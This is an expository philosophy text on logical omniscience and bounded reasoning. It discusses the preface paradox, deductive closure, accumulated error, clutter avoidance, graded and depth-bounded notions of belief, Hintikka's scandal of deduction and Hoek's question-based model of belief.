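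One could reply by keeping closure for single premises and giving it up for multiple premises. Critics object that closure seems just as obvious with two premises as with one, and that "I know P and I know Q, but I don't know that P and Q" sounds absurd. But if two independent premises are each 99% probable, their conjunction is still about 98% probable. The absurdity of losing knowledge by joining two premises is therefore weak evidence that knowledge survives joining hundreds.

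Another reply keeps multi-premise closure and denies that knowledge requires high probability. Williamson and Martin Smith have defended views on which the author can know that her book is free of errors even though this is improbable on her evidence. Smith's account of justified belief replaces probability with normic support. Evidence normically supports a belief if, given that evidence, the belief's falsehood would need more explanation than its truth. A lottery ticket's winning would need no special explanation, so you are not justified in believing that yours will lose. An error in any particular statement of a carefully checked book would need one, so the author is justified in believing that the whole book is correct and is not justified in apologising for errors. That is hard to accept if her last five books, checked with equal care, all contained mistakes.

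The author could also assign each statement a probability instead of simply believing it. Gilbert Harman argues in *Logic and Reasoning* (1984; van Benthem's paper has the same title) that finite creatures can rarely reason this way, because the memory and computation required can grow exponentially. With 100 atomic sentences, a complete assignment gives a probability to each of the 2¹⁰⁰ rows of the truth table. The usual theory also requires certainty about every logical truth, so it again requires logical omniscience. In *Solving the Problem of Logical Omniscience*, Dogramaci argues that this requirement is indefensible even for an ideally rational person, and proposes dynamic norms for reasoning instead.

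Harman accepts the author's position as it stands. He writes that a rational person who knows she is fallible ought to believe that at least one of her beliefs is false. Her beliefs then cannot all be true, since if the others are all true, this belief is false. If he is right, the deductive closure of her beliefs contains sentences she would be wrong to believe, including the claim that she has made no mistakes.

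### A thousand steps

A reasoner can also make mistakes in the deduction itself. Suppose she starts from a single premise that is certainly true and reasons through 1,000 steps. If each step has a 99.9% chance of being correct, and her mistakes are independent, the chance that she makes none is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, again about 37%. If she also started from the 100 uncertain premises, the chance that all the premises were true and all the steps correct would be only about 13%. Her conclusion may still be true if she made a mistake, but only by luck.

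Maria Lasonen-Aarnio and Joshua Schechter have used such cases to argue against single-premise closure. They claim that the accumulated risk can prevent the reasoner from knowing the final conclusion even if she made no mistake. But if every correct one-step deduction from something known gives knowledge, then knowledge passes from line to line up to the last, as belief did in Bjerring and Skipper's argument. Anyone who denies that she knows the last line must therefore say that some correct step failed to give knowledge, although no step seems more doubtful than any other. Weng Hong Tang, among others, has defended single-premise closure against the argument.

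Checking reduces this risk without any new information about the subject. Suppose she goes through the deduction again and corrects nine slips in ten. The chance of an error at any given step falls from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000, and the chance that the whole deduction is correct rises from 37% to about 90%. Another check of the same quality would raise it to about 99%.

This assumes that each check is independent of the mistakes it is meant to find. If she misunderstands one of her rules, she will probably approve the same faulty step every time she reads it. A colleague, a different method of proof, or a program that checks proofs line by line, such as Isabelle, in which Ketland worked through Boolos's argument, would then help more than another reading. But a colleague's approval is testimony, and so, arguably, is the program's output. A reasoner who relies on reasoning alone must use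 the same abilities to make the deduction and to check it.

Rechecking the steps of an argument doesn't make its premises more probable. A reasoner can sometimes work out that her premises conflict, but she usually needs outside evidence to find out which one is false.

### Implication and inference

Suppose a man believes that his mother was born in 1950 and that he was born in 1961. It follows that she was at most eleven when he was born. When he works this out, he should suspect that one of the dates is wrong, and perhaps give up the one he has less evidence for, rather than simply add the conclusion to his beliefs.

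Harman would say the example shows the difference between implication and inference. Implication is a relation between sentences, so the two dates imply the conclusion whatever anyone believes. Inference, or reasoning, is the revision of beliefs, and it can remove beliefs as well as add them. Modus ponens is about implication and has no exceptions. A rule that someone who believes p and "if p, then q" may believe q would have exceptions, because when q is absurd she should give up one of the premises instead.

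The man's discovery also changes what follows from his beliefs. Deduction leaves people's implicit beliefs unchanged only if they keep all the beliefs they started with. If he gives up his belief about his mother's date of birth, her age when he was born no longer follows from what he believes. Deduction has then left him with fewer implicit beliefs, although he has observed nothing new.

Single-premise and multi-premise closure do not conflict with this, because neither requires him to believe that his mother was eleven. If he had known both dates, he could have come to know her age by deduction. Since the answer is absurd, he has good reason to think he never knew both dates.

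According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Normative Status of Logic*, Gottlob Frege thought that the laws of logic prescribe how everyone ought to think. Harman's distinction makes it hard to see how they could, since those laws are not about belief. John MacFarlane called a principle that would connect logic to belief a bridge principle, and Steinberger argues in *Consequence and Normative Guidance* that one can be found. A cautious candidate is that if A and B imply C, one ought not to believe A and B while disbelieving C. Under this principle the man could either accept the conclusion or drop a date, so it avoids Harman's objection about absurd conclusions. But if we extend it to any number of premises, the author who believes every statement in her book and disbelieves their conjunction violates it. A bridge principle therefore has to allow for the risk of error that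 accumulates over many premises, as well as for absurd conclusions.

### When the starting beliefs are inconsistent

Inconsistent beliefs imply every sentence in classical logic, and the derivation is short. If a reasoner believes both p and "not p", she can derive any q she likes:

1. p. She believes this.
2. Not p. She believes this too.
3. p or q. This follows from line 1.
4. q. This follows from lines 2 and 3, because one of p and q is true and it is not p.

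She could derive "not q" in the same way. But anyone who noticed that two of her beliefs conflicted would try to work out which was false, rather than believe every sentence and its negation.

If a reasoner believes p, "if p, then q" and "not q", she can restore consistency by dropping any one of the three, and logic alone does not determine which. She may drop the one with the weakest evidence, or the one whose loss changes her other beliefs least. Harman calls the preference for small changes conservatism, and balances it against coherence, the aim of explaining more and leaving less unexplained.

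Sometimes she has no good way to resolve the inconsistency, or no time to find one. Harman thinks that she should then live with it but keep it fairly isolated from her other reasoning, and that most people should treat many paradoxes this way. Lewis had done something similar without noticing, since he never used his three beliefs about Princeton together. In the preface case, the author could be consistent only by withdrawing her apology or giving up at least one statement for which she has good evidence.

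Logicians have also developed paraconsistent logics, in which a contradiction does not imply every sentence. A common argument for them is that classical logic must be wrong because people with inconsistent beliefs should not believe everything. This argument is unconvincing once we separate implication from inference, because a contradiction can imply every sentence without giving anyone a reason to believe them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to The Normative Status of Logic* reports that Steinberger rejects an influential argument for paraconsistent logic because it rests on a misunderstanding of logic's role in reasoning.

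### Clutter

Even a reasoner who never makes a mistake in reasoning, and whose beliefs are true, consistent and well supported, could have good reason not to draw most of the consequences of those beliefs. Harman points out that the mind is finite, and that it would be a terrible waste of time to fill it with as many consequences as possible. His principle of clutter avoidance says that "one should not clutter one's mind with trivialities". This principle applies only to explicit beliefs. Anyone who can add believes implicitly that 10,001 + 1 = 10,002, that 10,002 + 1 = 10,003 and so on, but these beliefs take up no room in the mind.

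Jane Friedman made the principle more precise in 2018. In her version, a proposition is junk for a person at a given time if settling whether it is true would serve none of that person's interests, and the person must not believe junk, however good the evidence. Friedman concluded that evidence alone can never require or even permit a belief, because the person's interests always matter too.

Balcerak Jackson, DiDomenico and Lota (*In Defense of Clutter*, 2022) object to Friedman's principle with an example. You believe, on good evidence, that it will rain, and that if it rains your neighbour will take an umbrella to work. You do not care whether he will, but another neighbour pesters you with the question, or it occurs to you while you are walking the dog, and you see the answer at once. You must not believe it under Friedman's principle, yet it is hard to see what you would be doing wrong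 if you did.

Friedman's defenders might say that you have an interest in any question you ask yourself. The answer would then no longer be junk, but the principle would forbid very little. It would permit beliefs that serve none of your practical aims, so it would no longer support the claim that practical interests limit what we may believe.

In another of Friedman's examples, you are trying to count the windows of the Chrysler Building in a limited time. You could form many beliefs about the people going in and out of the station nearby, but you would lose count. Balcerak Jackson and colleagues agree that you should not get distracted, but they suggest that your mistake would be to take up a question about the station and look for the answer, not to believe the answer once you had it. They think any rule against clutter would be about which questions to ask.

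It seems better to limit which consequences a bounded reasoner looks for than which ones she believes once she sees them. Generating consequences one after another would waste her time whether or not she believed them, and refusing to believe an answer she already sees would save almost nothing. Her practical problem is then to choose what to look for, and evidence for the premises does not settle that choice.

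Robert Stalnaker has argued that storing every consequence would be pointless even without limits on memory. An agent who could infer anything without effort would have no reason to store her conclusions, because she could work them out whenever she needed them. Storing them could even be a burden, because if she gave up a premise, she would have to find all the conclusions that depended on it. So it is not obvious that even an unlimited agent should aim for a fixed point.

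A bounded reasoner has more reason to store some of what she infers, since her inferences take time. A mathematician who has spent a year on a proof should write down the theorem, but need not write down that 10,001 + 1 = 10,002. Whether a conclusion is worth storing depends on how much effort it took to reach, how likely she is to need it again, and how much room it takes up.

### What can one ask of a finite reasoner?

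If nobody should try to believe everything that follows from her beliefs, we need another standard for reasoning well. Christopher Cherniak proposed a modest one in *Minimal Rationality* (1986). An agent must make some, but not necessarily all, of the sound inferences that are useful given her aims, and must sometimes remove inconsistencies that arise in her beliefs. If she made no such inferences, it would be hard to say that she had beliefs at all. Cherniak avoids both extremes that Duc described, omniscience and complete ignorance of logic, though he does not draw an exact line between them.

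Cherniak also used a calculation to argue that complete consistency is an unrealistic ideal for human beings. Even a computer that checked each row of a truth table in the time light takes to cross a proton could test the consistency of only about 138 independent beliefs in 20 billion years, which is longer than the universe has existed.

Danilo Dantas, in *Logical Omnipotence and Two notions of Implicit Belief*, asks which ideals a finite reasoner could meet in full. He calls a reasoner without cognitive limits logically omnipotent, and objects to any standard of rationality that only such a reasoner could satisfy. The best method for an omnipotent reasoner can be useless to a finite one. For example, if a problem has a test for correct answers, an omnipotent reasoner could solve it instantly by guessing at random and checking each guess, but a finite reasoner who did this might guess forever.

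Dantas does not object to omniscience as such, because it may be within a finite reasoner's reach if "belief" has the right meaning. His ideal reasoner believes all and only the logical consequences of the information she has, and those beliefs do not include every sentence. He compares four meanings of "belief":

| Kind of belief | She believes a sentence if | Can a finite reasoner meet the ideal in classical logic? |
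|---|---|---|
| Explicit | it is in her memory | No, because there are infinitely many logical truths |
| Implicit | it follows from what is in her memory | Yes, but almost everyone does |
| Accessible | she can infer it from what is in her memory | Yes |
| Stable | she would come to hold it and never drop it, if she reasoned for ever | Yes |

With implicit belief, the ideal requires no reasoning, since even someone with an empty memory who never inferred anything would meet it. The accessible and stable versions do require a person to reason well. Dantas shows that a finite reasoner can meet both in first-order logic. The reasoner starts with an empty memory and a complete set of axioms and rules, and follows a schedule that, like the one in step logic, eventually includes every possible inference.

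A reasoner's accessible and stable beliefs can differ if she sometimes deletes sentences from memory. Suppose she holds p, one available inference would delete it, and all the others would leave her memory unchanged. If she deletes p first, it is not a stable belief, but it is still accessible because she could have made one of the other inferences and kept it.

In classical logic, a reasoner with inconsistent information cannot meet Dantas's ideal under any of the four meanings. If she believes everything that follows from her information, she believes every sentence, which violates the ideal. She has to revise her information first, as Harman would advise.

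The stable version also requires the reasoner to have a memory that can grow without limit, and to fill it with trivial logical truths just to meet the standard. The accessible version does not require her to store them, so it fits better with clutter avoidance. But "accessible" here, like Duc's ⟨F⟩, means only that she can infer the sentence, however long that takes.

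## Is a consequence already known before it has been deduced?

A person who could infer something whenever she tried may seem to have known it all along. In Plato's *Meno*, Socrates says this about a slave boy who has never studied geometry. Socrates draws a square with sides two feet long, which has an area of four square feet, and asks the boy how long the sides of a square with twice that area would be.

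The boy says a square with twice the area would have sides twice as long. Socrates gets him to see that a square with four-foot sides has an area of 16. The boy then tries three feet, which gives nine, and admits that he does not know. Socrates draws the four-foot square again, divides it into four squares of the original size, and draws a diagonal across each, so that the diagonals form a tilted square in the middle. The tilted square contains half of each small square. Each half has an area of two, so the tilted square has an area of eight. The boy agrees at every step and concludes that the side he was looking for is the diagonal of the original square.

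Socrates claims that he taught the boy nothing and only asked questions, so the boy must have recollected what his soul knew before birth. Parikh (2007), in *Sentences, Propositions and Logical Omniscience, or What does Deduction tell us*, takes this to imply that nobody learns anything from deduction, and finds the answer unsatisfying. The answer also fits badly with the boy's first attempt. If someone had asked him then to fence off a field twice the size of a square one, he would have fenced off one four times the size, so he could not act on whatever knowledge he had at the outset.

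### Questions and hints

Daniel Hoek (2025), in *Minimal Rationality and the Web of Questions*, holds that the boy had all the geometrical intuitions he needed from the start, and that Socrates' choice of questions spared him the most creative part of the work. Whether the boy reached the answer by reasoning alone depends on whether those questions also gave him premises. Socrates asks leading questions. If the boy agrees that a diagonal halves a square only because Socrates seems to expect him to, he is relying on testimony, but if he sees for himself that the two triangles match, he is relying on his own judgement. Like a mathematician's notes, the drawing helps him keep track of a figure he could in principle have imagined.

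Some questions do carry information. *Resource-bounded inference with three-valued neighborhood semantics* (Klassen 2015) describes an exam that covers only the first five chapters of a textbook. One question is to name a general who won a major victory in 1976. A student who remembers nothing about any victory, but remembers that those chapters mention only one general, can give his name and will probably be right. She has inferred the answer partly from the fact that the instructor asked.

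The two cases differ in what happens if the reasoner stops trusting the questioner. The student would lose her grounds for the answer, but the boy would keep his because he checked each step. He therefore reached the answer by reasoning alone, though he might never have thought of drawing the diagonals without Socrates.

A person can also ask herself the questions. The philosopher Lawrence Powers, in *Knowledge by Deduction* (1978), asks whether any four-letter English word ends in "eny". Many people can't think of one. But someone who tries each letter of the alphabet in front of "eny" reaches "deny" at the fourth attempt. She already knew how to spell "deny", but she has now learned, without a dictionary or a teacher, that a four-letter word ends in "eny". Her method was certain to succeed within 26 attempts if there was such a word, whereas the boy had no comparable list of lines to try.

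### Storage and accessibility

Stalnaker distinguishes a broad and a narrow sense of "implicit belief" in *The Problem of Logical Omniscience, I* (1991). In the broad sense, which is Levesque's, a person implicitly believes every consequence of her beliefs. In the narrow sense, she implicitly believes only the consequences that are readily accessible to her. Ordinary speech is closer to the narrow sense. We say that a woman who has just seen that it is half past eight knows it is not yet nine, but we don't say that she knows every theorem of arithmetic because she knows the axioms.

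Stalnaker argues that the problem of logical omniscience is much more about accessibility than about which sentences a person has stored. A person can store a sentence without being able to access it. In an example from Hoek's *Questions in Action* (2022), Juliet comes home to a note with a phone number that is smudged except for the last four digits, 6300. She recognises the number as Romeo's. Later, she tries to call him from a phone booth, dials 212-529, and cannot remember the last four digits. She must have stored them, since she recognised them on the note.

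A sentence can also be accessible to someone who never stored it. Few people have considered whether 5,318 is even, but anyone who can read the number can immediately say that it is. For answering a question or choosing what to do, this is as good as having stored the answer. If everything that followed from our beliefs were equally accessible, we would never need to calculate. Hoek remarks that only someone who falls short of ideal rationality has reason to buy a calculator.

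One might therefore define explicit knowledge as whatever a person can produce quickly, say within ten seconds. Stalnaker shows what is wrong with this by comparing two questions:

- What are the prime factors of 1591?
- Are 37 and 43 the prime factors of 1591?

Most people need much longer for the open question than for the yes-or-no one. To find the factors, a person might divide 1591 by each prime in turn, and she would succeed only at the twelfth, 37. To check the suggested factors, she just has to multiply them and see at a glance that both are prime. Yet to answer either question correctly is to say that the prime factors of 1591 are 37 and 43. If she can answer only the yes-or-no question within ten seconds, the definition implies both that she knows this and that she doesn't.

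Distinguishing beliefs more finely would not help either, since she could answer both questions with the same sentence. Accessibility depends on the task as well as on the person. The factors, like the word "dreamt" in Elga and Rayo's example, are easier to check than to find.

This makes accessibility hard to model. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz notes that standard Bayesian theories of belief treat all of a person's information as instantly accessible. He would like a more realistic model that doesn't depend on how a mind stores information, such as whether it stores sentences. He thinks it isn't obvious that anyone can provide one, because what people find easy to retrieve may depend on low-level facts that follow no simple pattern.

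### Being disposed to believe

Robert Audi's *Dispositional Beliefs and Dispositions to Believe* (1994) distinguishes beliefs a person already holds from dispositions to form beliefs, though either can lead her to answer "yes" without hesitation. A sleeping person believes that Paris is the capital of France, and if someone wakes her and asks, she retrieves this belief from memory. But she is only disposed to believe that 5,318 is even, and she forms that belief when asked. We therefore need not credit her with infinitely many beliefs about which numbers are even, although she would answer correctly about any number she could read.

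The difference between believing something and being disposed to believe it can affect what a person does before anyone asks about it. Suppose a woman leaves home at 8:10 to catch a train at 8:40, and knows that the walk takes 35 minutes. If a friend asked whether she would be on time, she would see immediately that she would arrive at 8:45. But nobody asks, and she strolls. If she already believed that she would miss the train, it would be hard to explain why she wasn't running. Her behaviour makes sense because she is only disposed to believe it.

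So a person may not explicitly know a consequence even when it is very easy to draw. It is less clear how far dispositions to believe extend. The woman needs about a second to see that she is late. A good mathematician might come to believe a difficult theorem after a year's work, and it sounds odd to say that she was disposed to believe it all along. No obvious boundary separates the two cases, so some logicians replace the disposition with a scale.

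### Knowledge within a given time

Duc's *On the Epistemic Foundations of Agent Theories* grades knowledge by how long an agent needs to answer a question. Kˣφ means that an agent asked about φ can reliably answer "yes" within x units of time. K⁰φ is explicit knowledge. In one useful sense, the agent knows φ implicitly if Kˣφ is true for some x, however large. A chess player with a minute left on the clock can act on what she already knows or can work out in that minute, which is usually more than she knows explicitly and less than she knows implicitly.

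"Reliably" makes this stronger than ⟨F⟩Kφ in Duc's earlier logic, which can be true even if the agent would never hit on the right course of thought. For Kˣφ, she must be able to choose a procedure that works. Duc's basic system adds three principles to classical logic and some simple arithmetic:

- If Kˣφ, and y is greater than x, then Kʸφ. An agent who can answer in a minute can answer when she has an hour.
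- If the agent knows φ within some time and knows φ → ψ within some time, then she knows ψ within some time.
- If φ is a theorem, the agent knows φ within some time.

As in the earlier logic, the agent can come to know each consequence of what she knows. But she may know nothing within zero units, because she has not yet worked anything out.

Duc's first principle compares two deadlines for the same question. He points out that it doesn't assume persistence, so the agent may have forgotten the answer by tomorrow. But the principle for modus ponens does seem to need a little memory. If the agent spends ten minutes on φ and then ten on φ → ψ, she can combine them only if she still remembers φ when she finishes.

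Duc's procedures also include observing the environment, looking things up and asking an expert. On his definition, someone with a phone book within reach may know a stranger's number within a minute. The definition is sensible for predicting what she can do, but it covers more than reasoning. To measure how far she can get by thinking, we would have to allow only procedures that use information she already has.

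The time she needs also depends on the kind of question. Duc suggests that if questions of length n require f(n) steps, and the agent takes c units of time per step, she should answer within c × f(n) units. This estimate will often be too high if f(n) is the number of steps needed for the hardest questions of that length, since a long sentence may be obviously true.

### Levels of effort

Time depends on the speed of the reasoner, and Duc's notation doesn't show what made a conclusion slow to reach. Klassen, McIlraith and Levesque (2015), in *Towards Tractable Inference for Resource-Bounded Agents*, grade beliefs by the structure of the reasoning instead. A sentence is in level k if the agent can confirm it with at most k units of effort, where effort is the depth to which she must nest one division into cases inside another:

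- At level 0, she uses her premises directly. If she holds p and "not p, or q", she can eliminate "not p" and obtain q. She can also join two conclusions with "and".
- At level 1, she can pick an atomic sentence, suppose that it is true, and then suppose that it is false. If the conclusion is in level 0 under both suppositions, it is in level 1.
- At level k, both suppositions must put the conclusion in level k − 1.

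The reasoner with only modus ponens could not infer r from "p or q", p → r and q → r. Here, r is not in level 0, because no two of the premises combine directly. But r follows by direct steps if the agent supposes p, and also if she supposes "not p", which gives her q, so r is in level 1.

If an agent has finitely many premises, each of their consequences is in some level, because dividing on every atomic sentence amounts to writing out the truth table. Klassen and colleagues treat level 0 as a form of explicit belief and define implicit belief separately, as whatever is true in every classical world compatible with the agent's information. The levels above 0 lie between the two. With 100 atomic sentences, a program that tried every division would examine up to 200 suppositions at level 1, 40,000 combinations at level 2 and 8 million at level 3, while the whole truth table has 2¹⁰⁰ rows.

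Graded belief also captures a common use of "know". Someone might reason, "If I had an older brother, I would know about it. I don't know of one, so I don't have one." If "know" covered every consequence of her information, she would have to check them all before saying that she didn't know of a brother. If it covered only conclusions she had already drawn, she might not know of one just because she had never thought about it. Klassen suggests that she means something in between, namely that if she had an older brother, this would be obvious to her.

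But levels are a poor guide to human effort. Suppose an agent believes p₁, p₁ → p₂, p₂ → p₃ and so on to p₉₉₉ → p₁₀₀₀. She never has to reason by cases, so p₁₀₀₀ is in level 0, although a person would need 999 applications of modus ponens to reach it. Klassen accepts that the logic needs a better notion of effort to describe human performance.

Both scales also measure how hard it is to confirm a given sentence. Duc's agent answers "yes" when asked about φ, and the levels describe what an agent can confirm when queried. In Stalnaker's example, the query already contains the numbers 37 and 43, so neither scale measures how long it would take to find them.

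### How can a deduction be informative?

If the conclusion of a valid argument adds nothing to its premises, it is unclear what anyone gains from the effort of drawing it. Hintikka called this the scandal of deduction. The problem is especially sharp in the theory of information that Yehoshua Bar-Hillel and Rudolf Carnap developed in the early 1950s, in which a sentence is more informative the more possibilities it excludes.

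With two atomic sentences, p and q, there are four possible worlds. The premises p and p → q together exclude three of them, while the conclusion q excludes only two. On this measure, the conclusion is less informative than the premises. A tautology excludes nothing, so proving one gives no information.

Hintikka replied by distinguishing surface information from depth information. He worked in first-order logic, where any sentence can be rewritten as a list of alternative descriptions of the world. Each description specifies what kinds of individuals there are, how these are related to further individuals, and so on for a fixed number of layers. Some descriptions contradict themselves. Comparing the parts of a description reveals some of these contradictions, but others appear only when the description is expanded to more layers.

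We measure surface information by counting every description that passes the simple comparison as a possibility, and depth information by counting only the descriptions that are really consistent. Suppose that ten descriptions pass the test, that we weight them equally, and that in two of them A is true and B is false. The sentence "if A, then B" then seems to exclude two possibilities out of ten, so its surface information is 0.2. After adding another layer, the reasoner discovers that both of those descriptions were contradictory. "If A, then B" excludes none of the eight that remain, and she has shown that B follows from A. The sentence's depth information was zero from the beginning, but she has eliminated two apparent possibilities that she could not dismiss before.

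This seems right about many proofs, but Hintikka's measure has two drawbacks. No procedure can calculate depth information in every case, because it would provide a general test for first-order consequence, and no such test exists. The measure also implies that deductions in propositional logic are never informative, even though testing propositional consequence can take an enormous amount of work. In propositional logic, the descriptions are the rows of a truth table, and no row is contradictory, so surface and depth information are the same.

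Marcello D'Agostino and Luciano Floridi raised this objection in *The Enduring Scandal of Deduction* (2009) and proposed depth-bounded logics as a remedy. They distinguish actual information, which the reasoner holds, from virtual information, which she supposes for the sake of argument and later discards. If she can reach a conclusion from her actual information with simple rules for the connectives, the inference has depth 0, and they count it as uninformative. The depth increases with each supposition she has to nest inside another. For any fixed depth, a computer can test for consequence in polynomial time. Klassen and colleagues note that their own levels use the same idea.

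Hoek discusses a puzzle that illustrates it well. Jack is looking at Kate, and Kate is looking at George. Jack is unmarried and George is married. Is an unmarried person looking at a married person? In a survey by Maggie Toplak and Keith Stanovich, 86% of people said that one could not tell. In fact one can:

1. Suppose that Kate is married. Then Jack, who is unmarried, is looking at a married person.
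2. Suppose that Kate is unmarried. Then she is looking at George, who is married.
3. Kate is either married or unmarried, so the answer is yes.

The puzzle needs only propositional logic, so the deduction yields no information by Hintikka's measure. D'Agostino and Floridi assign it depth 1, because the reasoner must suppose something about Kate that the premises do not settle. Their measure better reflects what people gain when they see the solution.

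But other inferences of depth 1 are much easier. If Kate will take either the bus or the tram to work, and both pass the bakery, almost everyone sees that she will pass the bakery. Those premises mention the two cases, whereas nothing in the puzzle about Jack prompts the reasoner to consider separately the cases where Kate is married and where she isn't. People who hear the hint "either Kate is married or she isn't" usually find the rest easy. Depth doesn't measure how hard it is to find the right supposition. The chain of 999 conditionals also counts as uninformative by this measure, since it has depth 0.

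### Beliefs as answers to questions

The hint about Kate is a tautology, but it changes what people believe. Hoek builds a theory of belief around such cases. He treats a belief as an answer to a particular question, and models a question as a division of the possible worlds into alternatives. "What is the date?" divides them more finely than "What month is it?", so he calls the second question part of the first. He requires a person's answers to agree whenever one question is part of another. So anyone who believes that it is 13 March, as an answer to the question about the date, also believes that it is March.

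A minimally rational person therefore believes some consequences without further work, but only those that answer parts of questions she has already considered. Suppose Cob believes that Hob is five foot five, as an answer to "How tall is Hob?", and that Nob is five foot six, as an answer to "How tall is Nob?". He need not believe that Nob is taller. If he asks how tall the two of them are, he has to use both beliefs to answer one larger question, and he will then believe that Nob is taller. He gains a new belief without learning anything new about the world from the question. In the same way, Socrates' questions could change the boy's beliefs without giving him premises.

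Hoek identifies three limits on this kind of reasoning. First, a person may lack a concept that the question requires, which is why William III could not ask about nuclear war. Second, some questions are too big for a finite mind to hold. Hoek says that in a new city he can get from the hotel to the square, then to the museum and then to the restaurant, but has to retrace his steps to get back. A friend with the same information sees at once that the hotel is a few blocks away, because she has a view about the layout of the whole city. Trainee taxi drivers in London spend three to four years acquiring such a view of their city, and studies have found that the posterior hippocampus, a part of the brain, is larger in those who succeed. Third, a person may be able to ask the right question but never think of it, as happens to most people with Kate.

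A reasoner who had a view on every question would have no implicit beliefs left to draw out. If she believed A, and A implied B, she would have a view on a larger question that combines the one A answers with the one B answers. She would believe A as an answer to that question, and B would answer part of it, so she would believe B too.

The theory also allows inconsistent beliefs without dividing the mind into fragments. Someone may believe that Hob is taller than Nob, that Nob is taller than Cob, and that Cob is taller than Hob. Each belief answers a question about two people's heights. Any two of these questions have one person's height in common, and the beliefs do not conflict about that height, so the believer may not notice the inconsistency until they ask how tall all three are.

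Hoek admits that asking questions does not cover all deductive reasoning. In a proof by contradiction, a person supposes something false for the sake of the argument, which the model does not represent. Discovering an inconsistency can also force a person to give up a belief, but the model only adds beliefs.

Kipper, Kocurek and Soysal (2024), in *Idle Questions*, object that Hoek's theory still credits people with believing too many consequences of what they believe. In their example, Chip knows that the security code on his bank card is 107, and would say so if asked what the code was. Any answer to that question settles whether the code is prime, so the theory treats "Is the code prime?" as part of "What is the code?" The theory therefore implies that Chip believes his code is prime, and also that it is the 28th prime. But he could know the code by heart without having thought about either.

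One of Hoek's examples is open to the same objection. He says that Joe may believe there are thirteen cartons in a box, with a dozen eggs in each, without believing that there are 156 eggs. But if Joe's belief answers the question "How many dozen eggs are in the box?", then his answer settles how many eggs there are, and the theory implies that he already believes there are 156.

Juliet's phone call is also a problem for Hoek's approach, although he introduced it as support. In the phone booth, she believes that Romeo's number starts with 212-529, as a partial answer to "What is Romeo's number?". She also believes that it ends in 6300, as an answer to "Does Romeo's number end in 6300?". The second question is part of the first, so according to Kipper and colleagues, Hoek's principles imply that she believes the number is 212-529-6300, as an answer to the first question, and that she should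 be able to finish dialling.

The theory has even more difficulty with 1591. If its prime factors are 37 and 43 in every possible world, then asking what they are doesn't distinguish between worlds, and every believer already accepts the only answer. Zeynep Soysal, in *A Metalinguistic and Computational Approach to the Problem of Mathematical Omniscience*, follows Stalnaker in taking mathematical ignorance to be about how sentences relate to what they express. On this view, someone who doesn't know the factors doesn't know, roughly, that the words "the prime factors of 1591" pick out 37 and 43, which is possible because words could have had other meanings. Soysal recognises that this still ascribes too much mathematical knowledge to people if their knowledge is closed under entailment, and therefore combines it with a computational model of knowledge. Such a model could give a person a quick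 procedure for multiplying 37 by 43 but only a slow one for factoring 1591, which is the difference that Stalnaker's two questions bring out.
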